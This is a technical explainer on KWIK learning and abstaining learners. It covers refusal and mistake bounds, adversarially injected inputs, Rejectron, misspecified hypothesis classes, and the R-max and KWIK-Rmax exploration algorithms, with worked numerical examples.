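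This reduction in refusals is large, but it does little for the plant with one dangerous combination. For each new combination, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts "dangerous" and all the others predict "safe". Because that minority is as small as possible, a learner permitted one mistake never refuses, and it makes its mistake on the combination that causes the accident. The learner can limit how many mistakes it makes but can't choose which inputs it gets wrong, and a rare exception is always predicted by only a minority of hypotheses. The learner could instead answer "dangerous" for every new combination, but that would produce up to 2^n − 1 false alarms, as many as the refusals it was meant to avoid.

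For some other classes, a learner can be cautious without refusing often. A monotone disjunction is positive if at least one of certain features is on, like an alarm that any of several faults can trigger. In Sayedi and colleagues' algorithm, the learner keeps a list of undecided features, those that may or may not matter. It answers "positive" if a feature known to matter is on, and "negative" if every feature that is on is known not to matter. Otherwise, it answers "positive" if two or more undecided features are on and refuses if only one is. A refusal decides that one feature, and a wrong "positive" decides at least two, because none of the features that were on can matter.

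With n features, a relaxed learner that has made M mistakes can therefore refuse at most n − 2M times. For 30 features, its mistakes and refusals together never exceed 30. A KWIK learner might refuse 155 million times on the same class, because an adversary can show it only inputs with exactly 15 features on, and any one of these could be the only negative input among them. The gap is so wide because the exception is a negative input among positive ones. The relaxed learner errs only by answering "positive" when the truth is "negative", so if "positive" means "dangerous", all its mistakes are false alarms.

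### Random inputs with hostile ones among them

So far an adversary has chosen every input. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compromise mentioned earlier, in which an adversary injects inputs among random ones and the learner may abstain on the injected ones without penalty. The adversary can inject as many as it likes, and the learner never finds out which inputs were injected. The outputs are always correct, even for injected inputs.

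For thresholds on a line, this is enough for a learner that never guesses to succeed. The learner abstains only in the gap where the cut could still lie, and after n random inputs the chance that the next one falls there is about 2/n. Adding these chances over T rounds gives at most about 2 log T needless abstentions, or 28 in a million rounds. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap. Every answer is still correct, as KWIK requires, but the learner no longer has a limit on how often it may abstain on injected inputs, and its limit for random inputs grows slowly with the length of the run.

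Even without an adversary, a never-guessing learner for singletons can abstain on almost every round. If all billion inputs are equally likely, almost every input in the first million rounds is new, and the learner abstains on almost all of them. Goel and colleagues cite a general result based on the star number s of a hypothesis class. The star number is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a base hypothesis and, for each input, another hypothesis that differs from the base on that input alone. A never-guessing learner can keep its needless abstentions to a vanishing share of all rounds, whatever the distribution, only if s is finite. It then abstains at most about s·log T times in T rounds.

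The star number is 2 for thresholds. For singletons it is at least 2^n − 1, which is also the number of refusals a KWIK learner may need. For intervals on a line it is infinite, because a very short interval can contain any one input and miss all the others the learner has seen.

Goel and colleagues therefore let the learner guess when it would learn a lot from being wrong. They measure this using shattering, a standard idea from learning theory. A class shatters a set of inputs if its hypotheses produce every possible combination of outputs on that set. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Singletons have a VC dimension of 1, since no singleton is positive on two inputs.

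The learner in their main result knows the distribution, so it can calculate the probability ρ_k that the version space shatters k fresh random inputs. It starts with k = d and treats each new input as follows.

1. It calculates what ρ_k would become if the output were 0, and what it would become if the output were 1.
2. If both values are at least 60% of the current ρ_k, it abstains.
3. Otherwise it predicts the output that would leave ρ_k larger.
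4. When ρ_k has fallen to T^(−k), it moves on to k − 1. After the last level it stops guessing and predicts only if the whole version space agrees.

Each wrong prediction cuts ρ_k to less than 60% of its former value, so the learner can make only a limited number of mistakes at each level. Goel and colleagues also prove that random inputs rarely lead to an abstention in step 2. In expectation, the learner makes at most on the order of d² log T mistakes and 6d needless abstentions.

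This learner, too, guesses on singletons. Suppose again that all inputs are equally likely. A positive output would leave a single hypothesis, so ρ_1 would fall to zero. A negative output would remove one hypothesis out of a billion and leave ρ_1 almost unchanged. The learner therefore predicts "negative" for every new input. An adversary that knows the exception can inject it in the first round and cause a mistake, which the guarantee permits. Unlike a KWIK learner, this learner may answer wrongly. Its abstentions are limited only on random inputs, and the limit on its mistakes grows with the length of the run.

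Edelman and Goel note that the learner also needs exact answers to questions about the distribution, and that estimating those answers in the obvious way would take on the order of T^d samples or more.

### Not knowing which inputs are normal

To prove that a learner without this knowledge does much worse, Edelman and Goel repeat the singleton problem many times. For a million rounds, they use a tree about 1,000 levels deep in which every node has about 1,000 branches. The true function is positive on the nodes of one path down from the root and negative everywhere else. The adversary divides the run into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. In each block, the inputs are random branches of the node that the path has reached, and only one of those branches continues the path. One block, chosen at random, contains the genuine random inputs. The adversary injects the inputs in all the other blocks,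 and they look exactly the same as the genuine ones.

If the learner abstains, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the input was genuine and the abstention counts. If it predicts "negative" before it has found the right branch, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is wrong. It can't avoid both risks, and finding the branch in one block doesn't help with the next. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, the expected total of mistakes and counted abstentions is on the order of √T, or 1,000.

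*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) proves a trade-off between mistakes and needless abstentions. For some class of VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, an adversary can force every learner to make, in expectation, at least T^α/32 mistakes or at least T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions over T rounds. With a million rounds and α = 1/3, that means at least 3 mistakes or at least 5,000 needless abstentions on average. An algorithm by Goel and colleagues achieves this trade-off for VC dimension 1, so it is the best possible apart from constants and logarithmic factors.

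Yu and Blanchard also give an algorithm, AbstainBoost, for any class of finite VC dimension. The learner doesn't know which past inputs were genuine, so AbstainBoost creates a simple learner for every sufficiently small set of rounds. Each simple learner treats its rounds as genuine and uses them to estimate the shattering probabilities that Goel and colleagues' learner calculates exactly. At least one simple learner uses only genuine rounds, and that one makes few mistakes and few needless abstentions.

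AbstainBoost then combines the simple learners without knowing which one is good. It drops any learner that has made too many mistakes. A remaining learner that has predicted often must have been right most of the time, so a majority vote among such learners is usually correct. To exclude learners that rarely predict, AbstainBoost ignores a certain number of each remaining learner's early predictions, so the good learner loses only a limited number. It abstains when no remaining learner makes a prediction that counts.

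For any α between 0 and 1/3, AbstainBoost makes at most on the order of T^(3α) mistakes and, in expectation, at most on the order of d²·T^(1−α) needless abstentions, ignoring logarithms. At α = 1/4, both bounds grow as T^(3/4). These bounds hold against an adversary that fixes its injections in advance. For adversaries that react to the learner, Yu and Blanchard have a similar result for linear classifiers and some other classes, but whether it extends to every class of finite VC dimension is open. Edelman and Goel get the better exponent 2/3 against such adversaries for functions that separate points in a plane by a straight line.

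AbstainBoost shows that learning is possible in principle, but no one could run it, because the number of simple learners grows exponentially with the size of the sets of rounds, and each set has to contain thousands of rounds. At a million rounds, the logarithmic factor in the abstention bound is about 80, which pushes the bound for α = 1/4 above a million even if d = 1. Unless the unstated constants are very small, the bound allows the learner to abstain on every round in any run shorter than about a billion rounds.

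Yu and Blanchard also adapt AbstainBoost, with nearly the same guarantees, to a setting where the learner sees the output only when it predicts. This reverses the KWIK rule and suits cases where abstaining means nobody acts, so nobody finds out what would have happened.

### Looking at the test inputs first

A learner that starts with a clean set of training examples avoids the difficulty of telling genuine inputs from injected ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the learner n labeled examples from one distribution and n unlabeled test inputs. The test inputs can come from anywhere, and an adversary may choose them after inspecting the trained classifier. The learner looks at the whole test set before deciding which inputs to classify and which to reject.

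The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier h that fits all the training examples. It then searches the hypothesis class for a rival that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. If it finds one, the training data can't determine which of the two is right, so Rejectron rejects every test input on which they differ. It repeats the search on the remaining test inputs until it finds no more rivals. Each rival leads it to reject more than a fraction ε of the test set, so there can be at most 1/ε rivals.

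The guarantee on errors follows from how the search ends. The true function fits all the training examples, so it is a possible rival. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, the true function would disagree with it wherever h is wrong, and the search would not have ended. The guarantee on rejections holds because Rejectron never rejects a training example, so with enough training examples it will seldom reject new inputs from the same distribution.

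Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, both the share of errors in the test set and the share of rejections among ordinary inputs are at most

ε = √((2d/n)·log₂(2n)) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ)

For VC dimension d = 1, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000 training examples, ε is about 1.9%. Cutting ε to a tenth takes more than a hundred times as many examples. Ordinary learning needs only about ten times as many, because its error shrinks like d/n when training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate is unavoidable here, with a lower bound on the order of √(d/n) for the combined rate of errors and rejections.

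The learner needs the unlabeled test inputs because an adversary can find a single input that h gets wrong and submit it thousands of times, an attack that no individual input would reveal. If the learner had decided what to reject before seeing the test inputs, every copy would count as an error. Rejectron rejects the copies because a rival classifier disagrees with h on so many test inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues tested a variant that chooses what to reject without using the training labels. In one experiment on handwritten letters, they repeated misclassified letters many times in the test set. In another, they trained the classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capitals. The variant reached high accuracy, and most of the letters it rejected were adversarial or capitals.

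In the plant example, the result depends on how often the dangerous combination appears in the test set. Suppose the training set contains 100,000 harmless combinations. If the dangerous one makes up a tenth of the test set, the hypothesis with that combination as its exception fits all the training examples and disagrees with h on a tenth of the test inputs, so Rejectron rejects the combination. If the dangerous combination appears only once among 100,000 test inputs, no rival hypothesis disagrees with h on anywhere near the 1.9% of test inputs needed for a rejection. Rejectron then accepts the combination, and h almost certainly labels it safe.

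Rejectron replaces the KWIK requirement on each answer with a limit on the share of wrong answers. It has to collect a batch of inputs before it can respond to any of them. Its limit on rejections covers only inputs that resemble the training data, so it may reject every test input if none of them have anything in common with the training set. But it needs no outcomes after training, whereas a KWIK learner needs one after every refusal.

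Later researchers developed this approach under the name PQ learning, after the letters for the training and test distributions. Edelman and Goel describe their problem as the online version, which is harder because the learner must decide about one input at a time and has no training set that it knows to be clean. They also point to related work on testable distribution shift, in which the learner may reject the whole test set if it is not close enough to the training distribution.

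Rejectron's error guarantee depends on realizability, as a KWIK learner's does. The search reliably exposes the errors of h only because the true function is one of the functions it compares with h. If the true function is outside the hypothesis class, the search can end while h is still wrong on most of the test set.

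## When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Suppose a learner's hypothesis class consists of all functions of the form f(x) = θx, and the true function is x². The first input is x = 1. The output could be anything, so the learner refuses to answer, observes the outcome 1 and infers that θ = 1. Only one hypothesis is left, so the learner will never refuse again. It answers 3 for the next input, x = 3, although the true value is 9, and at x = 10 it will answer 10 instead of 100.

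Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning that the true function is outside the hypothesis class. In this case, Li and colleagues' definition limits refusals but not errors. The learner still meets the definition because it is allowed one refusal and used it at x = 1. The failure probability δ doesn't cover the error either, because δ allows for unlucky noise and assumes that the class contains the true function.

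### Why the learner seldom finds out

A learner can discover that its class is wrong if an outcome contradicts every remaining hypothesis, which empties the version space. This could have happened to the union learner choosing between a straight line and a distance function. For the input 1, the line predicted 5/3 and the distance function predicted 3. An outcome of 2 would have contradicted both, and the learner would have known that neither class contained the truth.

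But a learner sees outcomes only after it refuses, and it refuses only when its remaining hypotheses disagree. For yes-or-no functions without noise, the version space can therefore never become empty. When the learner refuses, at least one remaining hypothesis predicts "yes" and at least one predicts "no", so at least one is left whichever outcome occurs.

In the bar with three patrons, suppose that nobody is an instigator or a peacemaker, and a fight breaks out exactly when A and B are both there. On the first evening A comes alone and there is no fight. On the second, only A and B come and there is a fight. The only hypothesis that fits both evenings is that B starts fights and C prevents them. From then on the learner wrongly predicts a fight when B comes alone and a quiet evening when all three come, and it never discovers these errors.

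The exact linear learner also can't detect that the true function isn't linear. It refuses to predict only on inputs that are linearly independent of the earlier ones, and whatever the outcomes on those inputs, some weight vector fits them perfectly. The outcomes it sees therefore never contradict the class, however far from linear the true function is.

When observations are noisy, a poor fit can also look like chance. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.5 every day, and there are only two meteorologists, one who always forecasts 0.2 and one who always forecasts 0.9. Their expected squared errors are 0.34 and 0.41. The learner that compares forecasters eventually discards the second meteorologist and predicts 0.2 from then on.

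Even a learner that discovered that the truth was not among its hypotheses would have to start answering again once it had used up its refusals. A designer who wants it to stop and raise an alarm has to add that to the KWIK definition.

### What an acting agent could notice

An agent that acts on a learner's predictions may observe more than it passes on to the learner. *Large-Scale Bandit Problems and KWIK Learning* (Abernethy, Amin and colleagues, 2013) builds such an agent for multi-armed bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees only that action's payoff. In each round, an optimisation routine queries a KWIK learner for the payoffs of one action after another. If the learner refuses to predict an action's payoff, the agent takes that action and gives the learner the payoff. If the learner never refuses, the agent takes the action that the routine recommends.

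With payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent's expected loss per round, compared with always choosing the best action, is at most B/T + ε + δ, where B is the KWIK bound and T is the number of rounds. Abernethy and colleagues call it crucial that the learner doesn't need to see outcomes for the predictions it makes. The routine may query the learner about hundreds of actions in a round, but the agent can try only one.

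Suppose a website can show an advert at half size or full size, or show a standard banner known to pay 0.4. In every hypothesis in the class, an advert's payoff is proportional to its size. The learner refuses to predict the half-size advert's payoff, so the site shows it and it pays 0.5. The learner then predicts 1.0 for full size, and the site switches to it. But visitors dislike the large advert, and it pays only 0.2. The site receives 0.2 in every later round, but the learner never sees this payoff because the algorithm passes on payoffs only when the learner refuses to predict. A designer could fix this by comparing payoffs with predictions and stopping when they differ by more than noise can explain.

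That check would fail if the learner's prediction were too low instead of too high. Suppose the half-size advert pays 0.1 and the full-size one would pay 0.9, because visitors don't notice the small one. The learner predicts 0.2 for full size, so the site shows the standard banner from then on. The banner pays 0.4 every time, as predicted, which is 0.5 less per round than the full-size advert would pay. This is the same trap as in the navigation problem, except that the agent now has a KWIK learner, which was supposed to prevent it by refusing to predict whenever the data left the answer open. The learner didn't refuse here because every hypothesis in its class that fit the data predicted 0.2.

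### Two kinds of ignorance

A KWIK learner refuses to answer because it does not know which of its hypotheses is true. If none of them is true, it may fail to refuse, because the remaining hypotheses can all agree on the same wrong answer.

More data reduces the first kind and can hide the second. Before observing anything, the learner of θx would have refused to predict at x = 3. The observation at x = 1 was correct and noise-free, but it led the learner to make a confident error at x = 3 instead. So a falling refusal rate shows that the learner is narrowing down its hypothesis class, whether or not that class contains the truth.

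Someone who sees only the learner's answers and refusals may be unable to tell whether the truth is among its hypotheses. If the truth had been x instead of x², the learner would still have refused at x = 1, observed the same outcome and given the same answer at x = 3. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the protocol, such as an occasional check of an answer the learner was sure about. These checks must also include inputs where the hypothesis class fails, which may be rare.

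### Giving up the assumption

Learning theorists call a setting realizable if the truth is in the hypothesis class, and agnostic if it need not be. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2023) calls realizability "a rather strong assumption" and recalls that without it, an adversary can force on the order of √(T·L) errors in T rounds. L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes that the best learner can be forced to make in the realizable setting. With L = 1 and a million rounds, that is about 1,000 errors, ignoring constants, compared with one with realizability.

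Since no fixed limit on errors is possible, theorists usually measure regret, how much worse the learner does than the best single hypothesis in its class. *Online Learning with Abstention* uses regret for learners that may decline to predict. Low regret is weak evidence that any particular answer is right. For example, if the inputs 1 and 3 come up equally often and the truth is x², the best line through the origin by squared error is 2.8x. A learner that always used this line would have no regret, but it would answer 2.8 where the truth is 1 and 8.4 where the truth is 9.

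*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) stays closer to the original standard. It allows the class to have a nonzero approximation error, so even the best hypothesis in the class may differ from the truth. The paper shows that an efficient learner of this kind still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm, but that learning can be substantially slower than in the standard framework, even for simple problems.

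Small noise-free examples show how both can be true. Suppose the designer knows a number D such that some hypothesis on a finite list is within D of the truth at every input. Enumeration then needs only a small change. After each refusal, the learner discards every hypothesis whose prediction was more than D from the outcome. On a new input, if the highest and lowest remaining predictions are at most 2D apart, it answers with their midpoint. Otherwise, it refuses.

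The best hypothesis always survives because its predictions are within D of the truth. When the learner answers with the midpoint, that hypothesis's prediction is within D of the midpoint, so the answer is within 2D of the truth. Each refusal removes at least one hypothesis, because no outcome can be within D of two predictions that are more than 2D apart. The bound is therefore still |H| − 1 refusals.

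Requiring an accuracy better than 2D can make the problem impossible, even when some hypothesis achieves D. For example, suppose the class has only two hypotheses, "always −1" and "always +1", and D = 1. A learner that may be off by 2 can answer 0 to everything and never refuse. If it may be off by only 1.9, and every outcome so far has been 0, both hypotheses are still possible. The truth for a new input could then be −2 or +2, and no answer is within 1.9 of both. The learner has to refuse on every new input for as long as the outcomes are 0. If one of the two hypotheses were exactly right, the learner would refuse only once.

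An infinite class can require many refusals even at the looser accuracy. Suppose the class is the lines θx with θ between −1 and 1, for inputs between 0 and 1, and the truth is within D = 0.1 of some line in the class. The learner must answer within 2D + ε or refuse. An observation at a small x now narrows the slope only slightly, because an error of 0.1 at x = 0.2 can change the slope by 0.5. An adversary can make every outcome 0, start just above x = 0.11, and increase x by slightly more than 10% each time. This forces 24 refusals for ε = 0.01, and smaller steps force 231 for ε = 0.001. If the truth were exactly a line in the class, one refusal would be enough for any ε.

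The remaining error also affects an agent that plans with such a model. Suppose the agent knows the transition probabilities, but its predicted rewards can be wrong by 2D = 0.2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the errors in a policy's estimated value can add up to as much as 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The agent may overrate one policy by 2 and underrate another by 2, so the policy it picks can be worse than the best one by up to 4, when the most any policy can earn is 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. More experience would not shrink this gap unless the agent also had a better hypothesis class.

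### Where the error allowance comes from

On inputs between 0 and 3, the line 2.485x stays within 1.55 of x², and no line through the origin does much better. A learner given D = 1.55 handles the opening example much better. After observing 1 at x = 1, it keeps every slope from −0.55 to 2.55. At x = 3 those slopes give values from −1.65 to 7.65, so it refuses to predict, observes 9 and keeps only slopes between about 2.48 and 2.55. It then answers about 7.5 at x = 3 and about 2.5 at x = 1, even though it has already observed 1 there. Both answers are well within the permitted error of 3.1, which is about a third of the whole range of outputs.

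The learner had to be given D = 1.55, and calculating that value required knowing that the truth was x². A guess that is too low can still help. With D = 0.5, the learner keeps slopes from 0.5 to 1.5, refuses to predict at x = 3, and then observes the value 9. None of the remaining slopes gives a prediction within 0.5 of 9, so the version space is empty and the learner knows that either the class or the allowance is wrong. A positive allowance makes a learner refuse more often, which gives it more chances to discover the error. The original learner, which in effect had D = 0, refused only once and never discovered it.

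The single number D suits a class that is slightly wrong everywhere. If a model is right almost everywhere but badly wrong in one place, D must be as large as the error in that place. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with an Imperfect Model* (Jiang, 2018) considers a simulator that differs from the real environment in only one state-action pair, unknown to the agent. The paper proves that such a simulator does not always let the agent learn a near-optimal policy from significantly less real experience than it would need without a simulator.

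For example, a simulator might show no reward for any of a thousand actions when one of them does have a reward in reality. The simulator is right about the other 999, but an agent looking for the rewarding action still has to try about 500 on average, as it would without the simulator.

### Adding more hypotheses

The obvious repair is to use a larger class, which may add few refusals. If the class had been θ₁x + θ₂x², the observation at x = 1 would have shown only that the two weights add to 1. At x = 3 the prediction would be 3 + 6θ₂, which could be anything, so the learner would refuse, observe 9 and find that θ₂ = 1. One additional refusal is enough to correct every later answer, because linear regression without noise never needs more than one refusal per weight.

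When the data are noisy and the designer doesn't know which terms to add, including every candidate quickly raises the bound on how often the learner says "I don't know". Abernethy and colleagues describe a class for online advertising in which the payoff depends on pairs of features, one of the visitor and one of the advert. For example, an advert for premium housecleaning may do well in affluent neighbourhoods but badly in a city where the service isn't available. A class that scores visitors and adverts separately can't express this. With 30 features on each side, separate scores need 60 weights and pairs need 900. Strehl and Littman's bound for noisy linear regression grows with the cube of the number of weights, so using pairs makes it 3,375 times as large. Adding a third set of 30 features, such as the time and place of display, and a weight for every combination of three would multiply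 the bound by another 27,000.

Few large hypothesis classes also have known KWIK algorithms. As of 2013, Abernethy and colleagues considered noisy linear regression the richest problem with one. A designer could therefore add terms to a linear function, but had no general method for more complicated classes. Bayesian agents with very large hypothesis classes go further in enlarging the class, but have a drawback of their own.

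A learner can also assume much less about the shape of the function. Abernethy and colleagues mention that KWIK learning also works for functions that obey a Lipschitz condition, which limits how steep they can be. Between 0 and 3, x² is never steeper than 6. A learner that knows only this limit, and is allowed an error of 0.5, can repeat the outcome of any observed input within 1/12 of the new one and refuse if there is none. After observing only x = 1, it refuses at x = 3 because 3 is too far away, which is much closer to recognising the unfamiliar than anything the linear learner does.

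This method needs up to 36 refusals to cover the interval, compared with two for the class θ₁x + θ₂x². For functions of ten such inputs, with distance measured by the largest difference in any one input, it may need 36¹⁰ refusals, or about 3.7 quadrillion. It still relies on an assumption about the true function. If the function jumps from 4 to 40 at x = 2, and the learner has observed x = 1.99, the learner will answer about 4 at x = 2.01 without refusing.

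## An agent that explores whatever it does not know: R-max and its KWIK generalisation

Even if the hypothesis class contains the truth, so that a KWIK learner's answers are reliable, an agent that acts on those answers still has to decide what to do about a refusal. In the navigation problem, the agent assumed that an unknown cost was zero and took the path to learn the real one. Researchers had applied the same rule to whole MDPs before anyone defined KWIK learning, and had proved that it limits how often an agent acts badly, though a single bad step can still ruin every later one.

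### Explore or exploit

An agent in an unknown MDP can exploit, by taking the action that currently looks best, or explore, by taking another action to find out more. The early guarantees for general MDPs held only in the limit. For example, Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action in each state, converges to the correct values if the agent visits every state infinitely often. This guarantee doesn't bound the number of steps the agent needs before it acts well, and it doesn't provide a way to ensure the required visits.

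In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) proved polynomial bounds on the number of actions and the computing time that their algorithm, E³ ("explicit explore or exploit"), needs. The agent builds a model of the environment from its own statistics and explores if it finds a plan that would quickly teach it more. If there is no such plan, whatever it has yet to learn is too hard to reach to matter much, so the best policy in the model is close to the best in reality.

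Any such bound must also allow time for a good policy to collect its reward. If the only reward lies in a state that the best policy reaches with probability 0.001 per step, even an agent that knew this policy would wait about 1,000 steps for it. With discounting, the relevant time is (1/(1 − γ))·ln(R_max/(ε(1 − γ))) steps, where R_max is the largest possible reward. Rewards after that point are together worth at most ε. For γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 47 steps.

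Brafman and Tennenholtz's *R-max* (2002) removed the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting. Its agent always follows the best plan in its current model, but the model starts out far too favourable. In it, every action in every state gives a reward of R_max and leads to a fictitious extra state, where every action gives R_max forever. The agent counts how often it has taken each action in each state. Once a count is high enough, the agent marks that state-action pair as known, replaces its initial assumptions about the pair with the frequencies it has observed, and makes a new plan.

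Each plan then either earns close to the best possible reward or has a good chance of giving the agent new information, and the agent doesn't need to know which. This helps in games, where the opponent influences which states come up and the agent can't predict whether a plan will bring new information. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore proved their result for two-player games whose payoffs add up to a constant. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one move. Their proof gave a formal justification for optimism about the unknown, which was already a popular heuristic. A survey they cite had listed it under "Ad-Hoc Techniques".

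For N states and a good policy whose average reward takes T steps to settle, the proof requires roughly (4NT·R_max/ε)³ visits before a pair becomes known. With ten states, T = 10, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 64 billion visits to every pair. Later analyses need far fewer, but the first aim was to show that the number grows polynomially.

Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the agent always recognises its current state and is given the number of states and R_max in advance. "Unknown" therefore means only that the agent has tried a state-action pair on a given list too few times. If a driving agent's list has one state for a bend in the road, and the agent has learned that bend in dry weather, R-max will treat the actions it learned there as known on the first icy morning.

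### Replacing the counters with KWIK learners

Sham Kakade's 2003 doctoral thesis introduced a new quantity to bound, the "sample complexity of exploration", which is the number of bad steps in a run of unlimited length. A step is bad if the discounted reward that the agent can expect from its current state, given how it will go on behaving, is more than ε below the best possible value from that state. An agent is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of bad steps is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

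The bad steps can come late. If a door first opens after a million steps, an agent that has behaved perfectly until then may start taking bad steps behind it. The limit on the number of bad steps still holds, but we can't use it to predict when the last one will occur.

Li and colleagues point out that R-max meets this standard. The general algorithm, KWIK-Rmax, replaces the counters with two KWIK learners, one for transitions and one for rewards.

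1. For every state-action pair, the agent queries the transition learner for the probabilities of the next states and the reward learner for the expected reward.
2. If both learners predict, the agent puts their predictions into its model. If either refuses, it gives the pair the maximum reward and a self-loop, meaning that the action always leads back to the same state.
3. The agent computes the best policy in this model.
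4. It takes the action that the policy selects in the current state.
5. It observes the reward and the next state, and passes the relevant outcome to each learner that had refused on this pair.

A self-loop has the same effect as the fictitious state in R-max. In the model, the agent can repeat the action forever, so with R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9 an unknown pair has value 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the most any policy can earn.

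The agent may query the learners about thousands of pairs in step 1, but it takes only one action. A refusal counts towards the KWIK bound only if it is on the pair the agent tries, because the learner sees an outcome only for that pair. The plan also depends on the predictions for all the other pairs, and the KWIK accuracy requirement covers those because any of them could be the next input.

R-max is essentially the case with a separate die learner for each state-action pair. A designer who knows more about the environment can use a learner that generalises across pairs, such as one for linear functions. The agent then no longer has to visit every pair, but it depends on the learner's hypothesis class being right.

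### The theorem and its proof

Let B_T and B_R be the KWIK bounds of the transition and reward learners, and V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) the most that any policy can earn. KWIK-Rmax is PAC-MDP whenever both bounds are polynomial, and its number of bad steps is at most on the order of

(V_max/(ε(1 − γ))) · (B_T + B_R + ln(1/δ)) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))

The learners must be more accurate than the agent. Reward errors add up over the steps of a plan, so the reward learner needs an accuracy on the order of ε(1 − γ). The transition learner's error is the sum of its absolute errors over all next states. At each step, this error can change the estimated value by up to V_max times its size, so the transition learner needs an accuracy on the order of ε(1 − γ)/V_max.

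The proof first shows that the model is optimistic. The model is nearly right about the known pairs and assigns each unknown pair the value V_max, an upper bound on value in the real environment. The best policy in the model therefore has a value in the model of at least the true optimal value, minus a small allowance for the learners' errors.

When the agent follows this policy, it earns about what the model predicts while it meets only known pairs. Its returns in the model and the environment can differ substantially only after it reaches an unknown pair, and then by at most V_max. Let W be the probability that the agent reaches an unknown pair within the next H steps, where H is large enough that later rewards hardly count. The agent's real value is then below the optimum by at most W·V_max plus the small allowances.

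For example, if γ = 0.9, V_max = 10 and ε = 1, then ε can be split into four allowances of 0.25. Two cover errors in the model, one covers rewards after step H, and one covers W·V_max. Rewards after step H fit within their allowance if H = 36, and W·V_max fits if W is below 2.5%. In that case the agent is within 1 of the optimum, so the step isn't bad.

If W is at least 2.5%, the agent has at least a 1 in 40 chance of reaching an unknown pair in the next 36 steps. Until it does, no learner receives an outcome, so the model and the plan stay the same. When it does, at least one learner refuses and learns from the outcome. There can be at most B_T + B_R refusals in the whole run. Each takes at most 40 stretches of 36 steps on average, so it can account for about 1,440 bad steps. The term ln(1/δ) allows for runs in which the agent is unusually slow to reach the unknown pairs.

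### Finite and factored environments

In a finite MDP with S states and A actions, the transition learner has to estimate S·A separate distributions, each over S possible next states. Estimating one of them to a total error of ε_T takes on the order of S/ε_T² observations, so B_T is on the order of S²A/ε_T², ignoring logarithms. With R_max = 1, substituting the required accuracy gives a limit on the order of

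S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

bad steps. For ten states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is 200 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent that looks further ahead needs much more experience. If γ rises to 0.99 and ε stays at a tenth of V_max, the limit becomes 1,000 times as large.

A table of states also becomes unmanageable if each state combines many variables. With 20 yes-or-no variables there are 1,048,576 states, and with five actions the agent would have to learn more than five million distributions. In a factored MDP, the next value of each variable depends only on the action and a few of the current variables, called its parents. If each variable has at most three parents but the agent does not know which ones, four levels of KWIK learners, combined by the rules described earlier, can learn the transitions.

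1. A coin learner estimates the probability that one variable will be on after a particular action, given a particular setting of its three parents.
2. The input-partition algorithm combines the coin learners for all five actions and all eight settings of the parents, which makes 40 coins.
3. A learner for the k-meteorologists problem compares all 1,140 possible sets of three parents for the variable. Each set has its own 40 coins and plays the part of one meteorologist.
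4. The agent runs one such learner for each of the 20 variables and multiplies their predictions to get the probability of a whole next state. If any of them refuses, the combined learner refuses.

This makes 912,000 coins, compared with 800 if the designer had known the parents and could leave out the third level. The errors of the 20 variables add up, so each estimate must be 20 times as accurate, which takes 400 times as many observations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the KWIK bound is then on the order of 365 million divided by ε_T², while for the full table it would be 5.5 trillion divided by ε_T².

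The saving comes entirely from the assumption about parents. If some variable has a fourth parent, the learners may stop refusing to predict and make confident errors, as any KWIK learner can when the true function is outside its hypothesis class. The theorem also limits only the amount of experience the agent needs. Computing the best policy for a million states may still take too long, even with a perfect model.

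### Why a learner that guesses will not do

A mistake-bound learner always makes a prediction, so the agent cannot tell where to use optimistic values instead. As in the navigation problem, if a wrong guess makes an action look worse than it is, the agent avoids that action and so doesn't correct the error.

Suppose an agent can set 20 switches on a safe and pull a lever. One combination opens the safe and gives a reward of 1 each time, and all the others give nothing. The reward function belongs to the class of singletons, for which a mistake-bound learner makes at most one error by predicting "nothing" until it sees the combination that works. An agent that plans with those predictions has no reason to pull the lever. Unless it opens the safe by chance, it never gets any reward, even though all its predictions are correct.

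A KWIK learner refuses to predict the result of any combination that the agent hasn't tried. KWIK-Rmax assigns each of these the maximum value and tries them until the safe opens, after at most 1,048,575 refusals. No other agent could find the combination much faster, since a failed attempt rules out only the combination tried. Finding it takes about half a million attempts on average. The exponential KWIK bound for singletons therefore reflects how much exploration the problem requires, which the mistake bound of one does not show.

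Li and colleagues describe the KWIK conditions as sufficient for efficient exploration but do not claim that they are necessary. The example of the safe suggests that an exploring agent needs at least protection against estimates that are too low. A KWIK learner provides more than that, because its predictions must not be too high either.

### A trap that counts as one bad step

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 knows an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves it in the same state. Taking that action forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The agent has never tried the only other action. KWIK-Rmax values this untried action at 10, so the agent takes it. The action gives no reward and leads to a state where every action gives no reward forever.

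The agent has permanently lost a reward of 0.5 per step, but this counts as one bad step under the PAC-MDP standard, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current state. Just before the fatal action, the best possible value was 5 and the agent's was 0. Afterwards the best possible value is also 0, so every later step counts as optimal.

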